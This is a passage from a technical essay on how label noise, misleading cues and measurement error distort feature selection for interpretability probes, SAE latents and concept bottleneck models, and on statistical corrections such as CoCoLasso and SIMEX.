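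The theorem also allows for systematic errors that *f* can't describe, but these add a term to the error bound that doesn't shrink with more data. The term is proportional to the root-mean-square gap between the actual labels and those the model implies. If a cue makes 10% of the ±1 labels wrong, this gap is 0.63, while the signal *μ* is at most 0.8, so the theorem guarantees very little. It also doesn't determine which of two almost perfectly correlated features to select.

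The features in this theory can be hidden. Genzel and Kutyniok suppose that the researcher sees only a data vector, which is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a feature, plus noise. This sum has the same form as the one in the theory of superposition. If a probe is trained directly on the data vectors, its dot product with each direction is roughly proportional to the true weight of the corresponding feature. Reading off the weights therefore requires knowing the directions, and Genzel and Kutyniok concede that without this knowledge it is practically impossible to judge what a selected set of variables means.

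SAE latents violate the normality assumption because they are zero on most inputs and usually can't be negative. Suppose latent *x*₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and latent *x*₂ responds only to extreme cases, so it equals 1 when *x*₁ is 2 and is zero otherwise. Let the label be 1 whenever *x*₁ is above zero. The label depends on *x*₁ alone, but it equals *x*₁ − *x*₂ exactly, so a linear regression gives *x*₂ a coefficient of −1. Random label flips would shrink both coefficients by the same factor, so *x*₂ would still be wrongly selected.

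If the latents are independent of each other, irrelevant ones get a coefficient of zero, but the sizes of the other coefficients can still mislead. Suppose the label is 1 when either of two independent latents is active, where one is active on 1% of examples and the other on 50%. Both matter equally in the rule, but the rare latent gets a coefficient of 0.50 and the common one gets 0.99. This is because a latent changes the label only when the other is inactive, which happens on half of the examples for the rare latent and on 99% for the common one.

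### Flipping labels on real activations

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE latents make probes more robust to bad training conditions, including random label noise. They hoped that using a small set of meaningful latents would make a probe less able to fit noise. Their 113 datasets include tasks such as predicting whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, recorded the activation at the last token in layer 20, and passed it through an SAE. The SAE probes were L1-penalised logistic regressions on the *k* latents with the largest difference in means.

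Most of the study simulated a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best AUC on validation data. The baselines were logistic regression on the activations themselves, nearest neighbours, a small neural network and two other standard methods. The study then tested whether adding SAE probes to the list improved the result on test data. With plenty of clean, balanced data, the simulated researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result was slightly worse than without SAEs. SAE probes also did not help on average when data were scarce or one class was rare.

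For label noise, they flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels in steps of five percentage points and kept the test labels clean. This corrupted the validation labels as well, so they considered validation scores too unreliable to choose a method. With balanced classes and random flips, the expected validation score is

0.5 + (1 − 2*r*)(AUC − 0.5)

so the better method still comes out ahead on average. But with 20% flips, a gap of 0.02 between two methods shrinks to 0.012. With about 200 validation examples and a true AUC near 0.9, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the choice would be close to arbitrary. If the errors followed a cue, validation would be actively misleading, because it would favour the method that best reproduced the cue.

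Kantamneni and colleagues therefore fixed two methods in advance, logistic regression on the activations and a probe on 128 latents from an SAE with about 16,000. On average, the SAE probe did no better than logistic regression at any noise level, although it did better on some datasets. The results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar. One possible reason is that the SAE probe has to choose its latents using the same noisy labels, while an ordinary regularization penalty already stops logistic regression from fitting most of the noise. The study compares only prediction scores, so it doesn't show whether the flipped labels changed which latents ranked highest.

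Other results on SAE probes are mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work by Gallifant and colleagues in which SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets, but those probes combined latents from many tokens while the baselines used only one. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined tokens, SAE probes won 19.6% of comparisons against single-token baselines, but only 8.7% once the baselines could also use many tokens. Shabalin and Piotrowski later compared single neurons with single transcoder latents across the same 113 tasks and found that the neurons did better. This was not a study of label noise, but it also gives little reason to expect learned latents to have an advantage.

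One of the datasets, CoLA, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, turned out to contain real label errors. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences for which it did not match the label really were ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". The researchers then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences and treated the majority vote as correct. By this standard, 25% of the labels were wrong, compared with a 13% disagreement rate when CoLA's creators had checked the labels with human speakers. Some of the extra disagreement may therefore be due to the models' mistakes.

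They then trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the majority vote. On the sentences where the labels and the vote disagreed, the single latent did better than a probe on 128 latents, which did considerably better than logistic regression on activations. A classifier gets these sentences right only by contradicting the original labels, which random guessing would do half the time, so doing better on them does not by itself show robustness to label errors. All three had about the same overall accuracy, so the single latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. The researchers could also find the mislabelled sentences by looking at where logistic regression disagreed with the labels.

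### Correct labels and misleading features

Even when every label is correct, the selection can pick a latent that responds to a cue correlated with the concept in the dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and human texts more often ended in a space. Another latent reached an AUC of about 0.99 on each of three news classification tasks, apparently by detecting text length.

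They also tried to remove such latents by judging their descriptions. They took three datasets on which SAE probes did badly when the test texts differed from the training texts, and selected the top eight latents for each by difference in means. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each latent, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on the test texts by 0.024 for detecting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for a question-answering task. Pruning failed for recognising politicians. They report a 0.077 "increase" for this task in the main text, but conclude there that it needs all eight latents, and they list it as a failure in the appendix.

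Even where pruning helped, it recovered only a small part of the performance lost on the changed texts. The top-ranked latent for "living room" was relevant but too narrow. It had an AUC of at least 0.99 on the original English texts, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. The rankings were also unreliable. The latent that o1 ranked last, whose description was about scientific experiments, had the highest AUC of the eight on the French texts.

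A probe may use a cue even if the cue can't improve its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this in a setting they designed to favour the probe as much as possible. The labels are correct, and the activation splits neatly into concept features and other features. The network is frozen, so training the probe can't change this split. A linear boundary on the concept features alone can separate the two classes perfectly, and it passes through the origin because the data are centred there.

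The probe is a max-margin classifier, so its boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Unpenalised logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough on separable data. By the lemma, the max-margin probe will give non-concept features some weight if they can also correctly separate the examples nearest to the boundary of the best probe that uses only concept features.

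Suppose the nearest true statements have a concept feature of 1 and a cue of 0.2, while the nearest false ones have −1 and −0.2. A probe that uses only the concept has a margin of 1. Weighting the concept and the cue in the ratio 1 to 0.2 widens the margin to 1.02. A small enough tilt toward the cue always widens the margin, because the margin depends on the total length of the weight vector. At a fixed length of 1, lowering the concept's weight from 1 to 0.995 allows a weight of about 0.1 on the cue.

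Examples further from the boundary hardly affect its position. Suppose most true statements have a concept feature of 3 and a cue of −0.5, with the signs reversed for false ones. These examples remain 2.8 away from the tilted boundary, so they don't prevent the tilt. The cue is then negatively correlated with truth across the whole dataset, yet it still gets a positive weight.

The condition on the nearest examples is easy to meet in a large network. If there are at least as many other features as nearest examples, some combination of them will almost certainly separate those examples, even if only by chance. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the condition is necessary when there is only one concept feature. But the lemma guarantees only that the weight on other features is not zero, so that weight may be tiny.

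The argument also depends on measuring the size of the weights by their squares. The lasso uses the sum of their absolute values instead, so any weight given to the cue reduces the concept's weight by the same amount. In the example above, a probe that maximises the margin under this measure gives the cue a weight of exactly zero. A sparse probe can therefore avoid some of the cues the lemma describes, but not those that predict the labels as well as the concept does.

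Kumar and colleagues tested the practical consequences on activations from the language model RoBERTa and on a synthetic dataset that used sums of word vectors. In one case, the concept was whether a sentence contained a negation word, and the main task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. They first trained a main-task classifier not to use the concept. They then repeatedly trained a probe for the concept and deleted the probe's direction from the activations. If the probes had used only concept features, the deletions should not have affected the main classifier. Instead, its accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and the task were correlated in the data, but not when they were uncorrelated.

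In the synthetic dataset, the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length. Each could be predicted perfectly from its own features, so a probe for length didn't need to use number words. Task accuracy still fell to chance, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. But it eventually fell even without any correlation, because deleting enough directions destroys everything in the activation. The speed of the fall is therefore better evidence of cue use than the fall itself. On the real datasets, using the correlated features may also have improved the probe's accuracy, so those results don't isolate the lemma's more surprising claim.

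## What do noisily measured features do to the selection?

Random label flips shrink every coefficient by the same factor, so an irrelevant feature still gets a coefficient of zero. Errors in the features themselves do more damage because they move weight from badly measured features to well-measured ones, and can give an irrelevant feature the largest coefficient.

This problem arises whenever researchers use readouts as explanatory variables. Suppose someone wants to know why a language model answers "True" to some statements and "False" to others. They might train separate probes for truth, how familiar the names are, and the tone of the sentence. Then they regress the model's answers on these readouts, each an imperfect measure of its concept. The theory in this section comes from general statistics and assumes classical error, an assumption that is often wrong for learned latents. The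 experiments at the end use trained image networks.

### One noisy feature

Suppose the outcome is *t* = *βx*, but the researcher records *z* = *x* + *u* instead of *x*. The slope in a regression of *t* on *z* is their covariance divided by the variance of *z*. The error *u* has nothing to do with *t*, so it leaves the covariance alone, but it increases the variance. With unlimited data, the slope is therefore

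*β* × Var(*x*) / (Var(*x*) + Var(*u*))

which is the true coefficient times the reliability. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation.

Under classical error, the reliability also equals the squared correlation between *z* and *x*, so a correlation that seems tolerable can imply a lot of shrinkage. Brown, Weaver and Wolfson (2017), in *MEBoost*, cite a nutrition study in which reported protein and energy intake had a correlation of 0.336 with true intake. Squaring that gives a reliability of 0.11, so a slope would shrink to about a ninth of its true value.

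A probe's accuracy overstates how reliable its readouts are. Suppose half the statements are true, and the readouts follow a normal distribution with the same spread in each class. A probe with an AUC of 0.92 then has a reliability of only 0.5. Tiwari and colleagues' truth probe, with an AUC of 0.98, would have a reliability of about 0.68.

With a single feature, attenuation does little harm to selection, because the shrunken coefficient is still not zero and we can eventually detect it with more data. Problems arise when a second feature correlates with the first.

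### When a well-measured bystander competes with the cause

Suppose the outcome equals one feature, *x*₁, exactly. A second feature, *x*₂, has no effect on the outcome but is correlated with *x*₁, with correlation *ρ*. Both features have variance one. The researcher measures *x*₂ exactly but records *z*₁ = *x*₁ + *u* in place of *x*₁, where *u* is classical error with variance *s*. What coefficients does a regression of the outcome on *z*₁ and *x*₂ give?

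Least squares chooses *b*₁ and *b*₂ so that the residual has no covariance with either feature. This gives two equations:

(1 + *s*)*b*₁ + *ρb*₂ = 1

*ρb*₁ + *b*₂ = *ρ*

From the second equation, *b*₂ = *ρ*(1 − *b*₁). Substituting this into the first gives

*b*₁ = (1 − *ρ*²) / (1 + *s* − *ρ*²)

*b*₂ = *ρs* / (1 + *s* − *ρ*²)

Without measurement error, *s* is zero and the coefficients have their correct values of 1 for the true cause and 0 for the irrelevant feature. With *ρ* = 0.8 and *s* = 1, they are 0.26 and 0.59, respectively.

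The regression is working correctly. It predicts the outcome from the recorded values, and *x*₂ improves that prediction because it carries information about *x*₁ that the noisy recording, *z*₁, lacks. The best prediction leaves 50% of the outcome's variance unexplained using *z*₁ alone, 36% using *x*₂ alone, and 26% using both. Held-out data with the same kind of error won't reveal the mistaken selection.

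More data makes the wrong answer look more certain. If the variables are normally distributed, the coefficient of *x*₂ is about nine standard errors from zero with 100 examples and about 94 with 10,000. Methods for controlling false discoveries have the same problem, because *x*₂ does help to predict the outcome once *z*₁ is in the model.

The result depends on which feature has the error. The table shows the coefficients for *ρ* = 0.8 with different amounts of independent error in each feature.

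| Error variance in *x*₁ (the cause) | Error variance in *x*₂ (irrelevant) | Coefficient of *x*₁ | Coefficient of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Error in the irrelevant feature does no harm if the cause is measured without error. When both are equally noisy, the cause gets the larger coefficient, but the irrelevant feature still gets a substantial one. When only *x*₁ is noisy and we rescale both features to variance one, *x*₂ gets the larger coefficient if the reliability of *z*₁ is below *ρ*², which is 0.64 here. So if a researcher has an excellent probe for familiarity and a mediocre one for truth, and the two concepts are correlated, the regression can attribute an effect of truth to familiarity.

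Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error*, a review of the field, give a formula that helps to explain why the weight moves. If the errors are independent of each other, they add to the expected squared error of any candidate model the sum

Var(*u*₁)*b*₁² + Var(*u*₂)*b*₂² + …

Measurement error in the features works like a penalty on large coefficients, and the penalty is heaviest for the noisiest features. Least squares reduces this penalty by shifting weight to correlated features with less error. As a result, error in one feature generally biases the coefficients of all the others, including those of features measured without error.

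The bias can even reverse a coefficient's sign. Suppose *x*₂ slightly lowers the outcome, so that *t* = *x*₁ − 0.3*x*₂. With the same correlation and the same error in *x*₁, the regression coefficient on *x*₂ is +0.29.

Measurement error also weakens suppressors. In the invented truth example, the best probe was *x*₁ − *x*₂, where *x*₂ measured familiarity, and the redundant feature *x*₃ had a coefficient of zero. Adding classical error with variance one to *x*₂ changes the three coefficients to 0.5, −0.25 and 0.25. The suppressor's coefficient shrinks by three quarters because a noisy measure of familiarity can't cleanly remove familiarity from *x*₁. The redundant feature becomes useful because it contains no familiarity to remove.

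### The lasso with measurement error

*Measurement Error in Lasso* (Sørensen, Frigessi and Thoresen, 2012) analyzes the effect of running the lasso on noisy features as if they were exact. If the penalty shrinks to zero as the sample grows, the lasso's coefficients approach the same biased values as ordinary regression's, which are 0.26 and 0.59 in the two-variable case.

Lasso software usually rescales features to variance one. After this rescaling, a stronger penalty removes the noisily measured true cause before the irrelevant feature, *x*₂. The irrelevant feature has a covariance of 0.80 with the outcome, and the noisy cause has 0.71. As *λ* falls from a high value, *x*₂ therefore enters first, and it is the only feature in the model for every *λ* between 0.59 and 0.80.

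Sørensen and colleagues show how measurement error changes the irrepresentable condition and the minimum coefficient size, and they add a third requirement.

The irrepresentable condition keeps its form, but the covariances are now those of the recorded features. This can make the condition easier to satisfy, because noise weakens the correlations between true and irrelevant features. In the earlier case with correlations of 0.6, the total was 1.2, and it had to be below 1. Independent error with variance one in all three features doubles their variances and leaves their covariances unchanged, so the total drops to 0.6 and the condition holds.

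Correlated errors can have the opposite effect. With five true features that have positive effects, any number of irrelevant ones, and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of features, the total is 0.83 without error. Adding error with variance one to each feature lowers the total to 0.63 if the errors are independent, but raises it to 0.92 if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9. Probes trained on the same activations and texts seem likely to share errors, although Sørensen and colleagues didn't study probes.

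An easier irrepresentable condition is not enough for correct selection, because the measurement error condition must also hold. This second condition requires that when the outcome is regressed on the recorded versions of the true features alone, the remainder has no covariance with any irrelevant feature, whatever the true coefficients are. In the two-variable case, the best prediction from *z*₁ is ½*z*₁, so the remainder is *x*₁ − ½*z*₁. Its covariance with *x*₂ is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The irrepresentable condition holds here, with a total of 0.57, but *x*₂ still enters the model because it helps explain the part of the outcome that the noisy *z*₁ misses.

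The measurement error condition holds if the true features and their errors are uncorrelated with the irrelevant ones, which Sørensen and colleagues consider unlikely in most applications. It also holds if the covariance matrix of the errors is proportional to that of the features. They argue that the condition is essentially necessary with large samples, but they prove a necessary condition only for outcomes without noise of their own.

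Measurement error also raises the minimum signal, the smallest true coefficient for which the lasso's guarantee holds. If the outcome depends on *x*₁ but the researcher has *z*₁, the error *u*₁ times the coefficient of *x*₁ becomes part of the noise in the outcome. The guarantee that the lasso keeps every true feature requires a *λ* large enough to outweigh this combined noise, and true coefficients larger than a multiple of that *λ*. As the data grow, the required coefficient size falls towards zero if the features are exact but levels off if they are noisy, because *u*₁ is part of both the noise and the recorded feature, so their covariance does not average out. A true feature with a small coefficient may therefore stay outside the guarantee however many examples the researcher collects.

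### Why false selections suffer most

Brown and colleagues conclude from the form of these bounds that measurement error distorts the selection of irrelevant features more than that of relevant ones. A relevant feature with a large coefficient can lose half of it and still be far from zero. An irrelevant feature is left out of the model only if its estimated coefficient is exactly zero, so very little leftover covariance is enough to select it wrongly.

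Irrelevant features also usually far outnumber relevant ones, and each can help to replace the noisy cause. Suppose there are five irrelevant features instead of one, each with a correlation of 0.8 with *x*₁ and correlated with the others only through *x*₁. With unlimited data and *s* = 1, each irrelevant feature gets a coefficient of 0.20, while the true cause gets 0.09. The fitted model therefore has six features instead of the correct one, and the true cause ranks last among them.

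Simulations give this argument some support. Sørensen and colleagues generated 100 examples with 500 candidate features, only five of which mattered, and chose *λ* by cross-validation. In one set of runs, the features were in ten groups of 50, with strong correlations between neighbours in each group. With an error variance of 0.4, the lasso found an average of 3.8 of the five true features and 34.6 irrelevant ones, so about nine in ten of its selections were false.

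These false selections can't all be attributed to measurement error, because the simulations had no comparison with exact features, and a cross-validated lasso often selects too many features even from clean data. The effect of increasing the error is better evidence. When the error variance rose from 0.2 to 0.4, false selections rose from 31.6 to 34.6 with correlated features but fell from 24.8 to 23.1 with uncorrelated ones. This pattern is expected under the measurement error condition, which uncorrelated features satisfy. But the increase with correlated features is less than two standard errors, so it could easily be chance. A version of the lasso that corrects for measurement error made fewer false selections in every setting, which also suggests that the error caused some of them.

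Measurement error can also make the lasso miss relevant features. Brown and colleagues simulated 80 examples with 100 features, ten of them relevant, and an error variance of 0.75. At the penalty that gave the best predictions, the ordinary lasso found 98% of the relevant features and wrongly selected 25% of the irrelevant ones. When they gave the errors a correlation of 0.3 within groups of ten features, the lasso found only 80% of the relevant features, while the share of irrelevant features it selected fell slightly to 21%. All ten relevant features were in one group and had equal coefficients, so their errors added up instead of partly cancelling. This raises the variance of the combined error from 7.5 to about 28, which is enough to obscure some of the signal.

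### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept predictor detects named concepts, such as "has a grey back", in a picture of an animal. The output layer then predicts the species from those concepts alone. This is much like a regression on a set of readouts, except that the designers built the readouts into the network.

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) tested how wrong concept labels affect these networks. They used two image datasets. CUB has about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no concepts, and AwA2 has about 37,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts. They flipped each concept label in the training data independently with a fixed probability. They also replaced each class label (the species or animal) with a random other class, with the same probability.

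In the main experiments, the two parts of the network were trained separately. The output layer learned to predict the recorded class from the recorded concept labels, so it was a regression on noisy features. The table shows the results in per cent. Task accuracy is the share of pictures that the network assigns to the right class.

| Labels flipped | Task accuracy, AwA2 | Task accuracy, CUB | Concept accuracy, CUB | Task accuracy on CUB after correcting every concept |
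|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.5 | 74.3 | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 85.5 | 57.7 | 93.8 | 98.4 |
| 20 | 82.3 | 50.3 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
| 30 | 77.1 | 23.3 | 89.1 | 89.4 |
| 40 | 41.9 | 4.0 | 85.4 | 53.1 |

Errors in the concept labels caused nearly all of this damage. Flipping only the concept labels lowered task accuracy almost as much as corrupting both kinds of label, while noise in the class labels alone did little. This fits the theory's predictions for the two kinds of error. Park and colleagues offer a different but compatible explanation, that a single linear layer has too little capacity to fit wrong class labels.

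Reliability falls faster than the flip rate suggests, which helps explain why the collapse at 40% looks abrupt. Flips aren't classical measurement error, so the squared correlation between true and recorded labels is only a rough substitute for reliability. For a concept present in half of the pictures, the squared correlation is 0.64 with 10% flips and 0.04 with 40%. With 40% flips, it drops to about 0.015 for a concept present in one picture in ten.

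Average concept accuracy hides large differences between concepts. About 23% of the bird concepts lost more accuracy than the average concept. With 40% flips, the network got these concepts right only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. Park and colleagues suggest that rare concepts lose the most accuracy because false positives outnumber their few real examples. The concepts that lost more than average were also the useful ones. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most weight in the clean model all belonged to this group.

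The weights changed largely as the two-variable case suggests. For a sparrow species that Park and colleagues examined in detail, the five most important concepts kept roughly the same order with 20% flips. With 40% flips, they lost most of their weight and irrelevant concepts gained large weights. A blackbird species showed the same pattern. These are only two examples, and because the output layer had no sparsity penalty, they show changes in the weights rather than in which concepts were selected.

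Park and colleagues also measured concept alignment, a score for how well the network's internal representation of each concept matches the concept's true values. On CUB, the score fell from 84.3% with clean labels to 71.8% with 20% of labels flipped and 58.4% with 40% flipped. On AwA2, it fell from 76.4% to 68.5% over the same range.

These models are attractive partly because a person can replace a wrong concept prediction with the right value. With 20% flips, correcting ten random concepts per picture raised task accuracy on CUB from 50.3% to 62.1%, and correcting the ten with the least certain predictions raised it to 82.0%. With 40% flips, correcting the ten least certain raised accuracy only from 4.0% to 10.7%. Correcting every concept raised it to 53.1%, which is still worse than the clean model without any corrections. All the inputs to the output layer were then right, so the remaining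 mistakes must have come from its weights.

Training both parts of the network together preserved prediction accuracy much better, but not concept accuracy. With 40% flips, this version classified 50.1% of the birds correctly instead of 4.0%, but its concept accuracy dropped to 57.3%. The concept layer still carried information about the species, but its units no longer represented the concepts they were named after.

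Systematic errors also left a network fairly accurate even though its concepts were often wrong. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assign the concepts to each bird species, and its answers agreed with the human labels only 21.8% of the time. A network trained on these answers still reached a task accuracy of 68.5%, a loss of 5.8 percentage points, whereas flipping just 10% of the labels at random had lowered accuracy by 16.6 points. This is probably because ChatGPT labelled whole species at once, so every picture of a species had the same wrong concepts. The network could learn these as a consistent code and classify most of the birds correctly, even though the concepts were wrong as explanations.

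## Can the measurement error be corrected?

Measurement error biases a regression in a predictable way, so a researcher who knows how large the errors are can undo the bias. The main correction methods come from general statistics, and their inventors tested them on simulated data rather than network activations. For probes, finding out how large the errors are is harder than correcting the bias.

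### Subtracting the error covariance

The lasso needs only two things from the data. One is *C*, the covariance matrix of the features, and the other is *c*, the list of each feature's covariance with the outcome. Up to a constant, the lasso minimises

½ *β*ᵀ*Cβ* − *c*·*β* + *λ*(|*β*₁| + … + |*β*ₚ|)

where *β*ᵀ*Cβ* is the variance of the weighted sum of the features. Classical error leaves *c* unchanged but adds the covariance matrix of the errors to *C*. Datta and Zou (2015), in *CoCoLasso for High-Dimensional Error-in-Variables Regression*, describe a correction by Loh and Wainwright that simply subtracts the error covariance again.

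In the two-variable example from the last section, the outcome equals *x*₁, the irrelevant feature *x*₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with *x*₁, and the researcher records *x*₁ with an error variance of 1. The recorded feature *z*₁ has a variance of 2. Subtracting 1 from that variance restores the true covariance matrix, and the regression gives the correct coefficients of 1 and 0. The table shows the results of subtracting other amounts.

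| Error variance subtracted | Coefficient of the true cause | Coefficient of the irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.38 | −0.31 |
| 1.2 | 2.25 | −1.00 |

If we subtract half of the error variance, the irrelevant feature still ranks above the true cause. The true cause ranks higher only when we subtract more than 0.55. Subtracting too much is even more dangerous, because the coefficients grow quickly and the irrelevant feature starts to look like a suppressor.

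The correction also amplifies chance variation. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague simulated 500 examples with 100 features, a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring features and an error variance of 0.75. When they subtracted the correct error covariance in ordinary regression, the median prediction error was about 50,000, compared with 2 for a regression on the exact features. Adding a penalty on squared coefficients solved the problem, so the correction needs a penalty even when sparsity isn't the goal.

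### Repairing the covariance matrix

No weighted sum of real variables can have a negative variance, which makes their covariance matrix positive semi-definite. Subtraction can destroy this property. If we subtract 1.5 in the two-variable example, the combination *z*₁ − 0.8*x*₂ gets a "variance" of −0.14.

With more features than examples, subtracting the error covariance produces negative variances even if that covariance is exactly right. Suppose there are 100 examples and 250 features. Then at least 150 independent combinations of the features have zero variance in the sample. Subtracting an error variance of 1 from every feature changes each of these zero variances to −1.

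The lasso then has no solution because its objective can fall without limit. Along a direction with negative variance, the first term of the objective falls with the square of the coefficients, while the penalty grows only in proportion to them. Loh and Wainwright prevent this by capping the sum of the absolute coefficients. The problem can still have several local minima, but they prove that a simple descent algorithm ends up close to a global one if the cap is right. Datta and Zou object that the right cap depends on the true coefficients, which the researcher doesn't know.

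Their own method, CoCoLasso, replaces the corrected matrix with the nearest positive semi-definite one, where "nearest" means that the largest change to any entry is as small as possible. In the example, after subtracting 1.5, each entry changes by only about 0.045. The problem is then convex again, and ordinary lasso software can solve it. The replacement can at most double the largest error in any entry. This follows from the triangle inequality, because the true covariance matrix is itself positive semi-definite, so the nearest such matrix is at least as close to the corrected one as the true matrix is. But the replacement doesn't fix a wrong estimate of the error variance. In the example, it leaves *x*₁ with a variance of 0.55 instead of 1.

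Datta and Zou prove that CoCoLasso finds the right support and the right signs with a probability that approaches one as the data grow. They assume that the errors are independent from one example to the next, that very large errors are rare, and that the researcher knows the error covariance. The true features must satisfy a strict version of the irrepresentable condition, and every true coefficient must be much larger than

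*k*√(*ζ* log *p* / *n*)

where *k* is the size of the support and *ζ* grows with the error variance. This threshold falls to zero as the number of examples grows. Without a correction, it levels off.

The correction restores the correlations between the true features, including those that make the lasso select a false feature. In the earlier case with correlations of 0.6, subtracting the error raises the total in the irrepresentable condition from 0.6 back to 1.2, above the limit of 1. The corrected lasso therefore still selects the false feature, no matter how precisely we know the error.

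Datta and Zou also extend the method to features multiplied by random errors, which includes values missing at random. This model would fit an SAE latent that failed to activate on a random 20% of the examples where it should, but real latents probably fail more systematically.

The choice of *λ* needs correcting too, because ordinary cross-validation measures how well the coefficients predict the outcome from the noisy features. In the two-variable example, the correct coefficients of 1 and 0 have a mean squared error of 1 on this test, no better than always predicting the average. The biased coefficients have an error of 0.26, so cross-validation would select them over the correct ones. Datta and Zou's version of cross-validation uses the corrected and repaired covariance matrix in each test fold. The uncorrected coefficients are the better choice for someone who only wants good predictions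 from equally noisy readouts.

### Allowing for errors without knowing their covariance

The matrix uncertainty selector, by Rosenbaum and Tsybakov, doesn't need the error covariance. It requires only a bound *δ* on the size of any single error, together with the usual allowance *λ* for noise in the outcome. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague describe how it works. Among all sets of coefficients that keep every feature's covariance with the residual below

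*λ* + *δ*(1 + *δ*)(|*β*₁| + … + |*β*ₚ|)

in absolute value, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients.

The extra term is there to keep the true coefficients among the candidates. If no error in the features exceeds *δ*, these errors can change the true model's residual by at most *δ* times the sum of the absolute values of the model's coefficients. The factor 1 + *δ* allows for the size of the recorded features, which also contain errors. When *δ* = 0, the method is the Dantzig selector, which is closely related to the lasso.

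Rosenbaum and Tsybakov prove that their method estimates the coefficients consistently and finds the right signs if the features aren't too strongly correlated, the support is small, and *λ* and *δ* are small enough. The errors in the two-variable example are far too large for this result to apply. With normal errors of variance one and a thousand examples, the largest error will be at least about 3. Setting *δ* = 3 allows so much slack that the selector returns coefficients of 0.07 and 0. It picks the right feature only because of the units. If the researcher first rescales both recorded features to variance one, the selector picks only the irrelevant feature.

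Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague compared the methods on simulated data with 200 examples, 5,000 features and an error variance of 0.75. The subtraction methods used the true error covariance. The table shows the average number of features each method selected, with the number of correct ones in brackets.

| Method | 5 relevant features | 10 relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso on the exact features | 8 (5) | 25 (10) |
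| Lasso on the noisy features | 34 (5) | 29 (5) |
| Subtraction with a cap on the coefficients | 9 (5) | 8 (3) |
| CoCoLasso | 45 (5) | 38 (7) |
| Matrix uncertainty selector | 15 (5) | 18 (5) |

Their results are mixed, although they conclude that the corrections consistently improve on the uncorrected lasso. CoCoLasso selected more false features than the uncorrected lasso in both settings. The capped method removed most of the false selections, but with ten relevant features it also missed seven of them. In Datta and Zou's simulations, with 100 examples and 250 features, only three of them relevant, CoCoLasso typically selected 10 to 21 irrelevant features. CoCoLasso's guarantee is for a well-chosen *λ* and large samples, and neither simulation has both.

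### Adding noise to remove it

Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, measures the effect of the error by making it worse. Nghiem and Potgieter (2018), in *Simulation—Selection—Extrapolation*, describe the steps:

1. Choose several noise levels *m*, such as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.
2. At each level, add random noise to the recorded features, with *m* times the covariance of the original errors. The total error is now 1 + *m* times as large as before.
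3. Fit the uncorrected model to the noisier data. Repeat this many times with fresh noise and average the coefficients.
4. Fit a curve to each coefficient as a function of *m*, and extend the curve back to *m* = −1, where the total error would be zero.

The method works with almost any model, including logistic regression for true-or-false outcomes. It assumes normal errors with a known covariance, although in practice it seems to work with other distributions too. Its accuracy depends on the shape of the curve. In the two-variable example, as the noise level *m* goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the coefficient of the true cause falls from 0.26 to 0.15 to 0.11, and that of the irrelevant feature rises from 0.59 to 0.68 to 0.71. A quadratic curve through these points gives 0.44 and 0.45 at *m* = −1, so the two coefficients are about equal. A curve of the form *a* + *b*/(*c* + *m*) gives exactly 1 and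 0. The quadratic is still a common choice because it is easier to fit and less erratic.

SIMEX also destroys sparsity. If the lasso selects an irrelevant feature at even one noise level, its extrapolated coefficient at *m* = −1 will generally be nonzero. Nghiem and Potgieter therefore add a selection step before the extrapolation. For each feature, they fit a quadratic to the path of coefficients, with a penalty that either keeps all three of the quadratic's parameters or sets them all to zero. They then extrapolate coefficients only for the remaining features, without a penalty.

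Their simulations used 300 examples, up to 600 features and a reliability of about 0.83. With five equal true coefficients, the method selected exactly the right features in all 500 runs, while the ordinary lasso made about one false selection per run. When the coefficients ranged from 1 down to 1/5, the method still made no false selections but missed about one true feature per run. However, correlations between neighbouring features were only 0.25, so no irrelevant feature could easily serve as a proxy for a true one. In the two-variable example, the selection step would do harm because it uses coefficients from the uncorrected model. The irrelevant feature has the larger coefficient in that model at every noise level, so a strong enough penalty would remove the true cause first.

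### Where could the error covariance come from?

All of these methods except the matrix uncertainty selector need the error covariance as an input. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague couldn't apply any correction to their genetic dataset because its error covariance was unknown. The standard way to estimate the error covariance is to measure each example more than once, compute the covariance of each example's measurements around their own average, and then average over examples. With two measurements per example, the error variance is half the mean squared difference between them.

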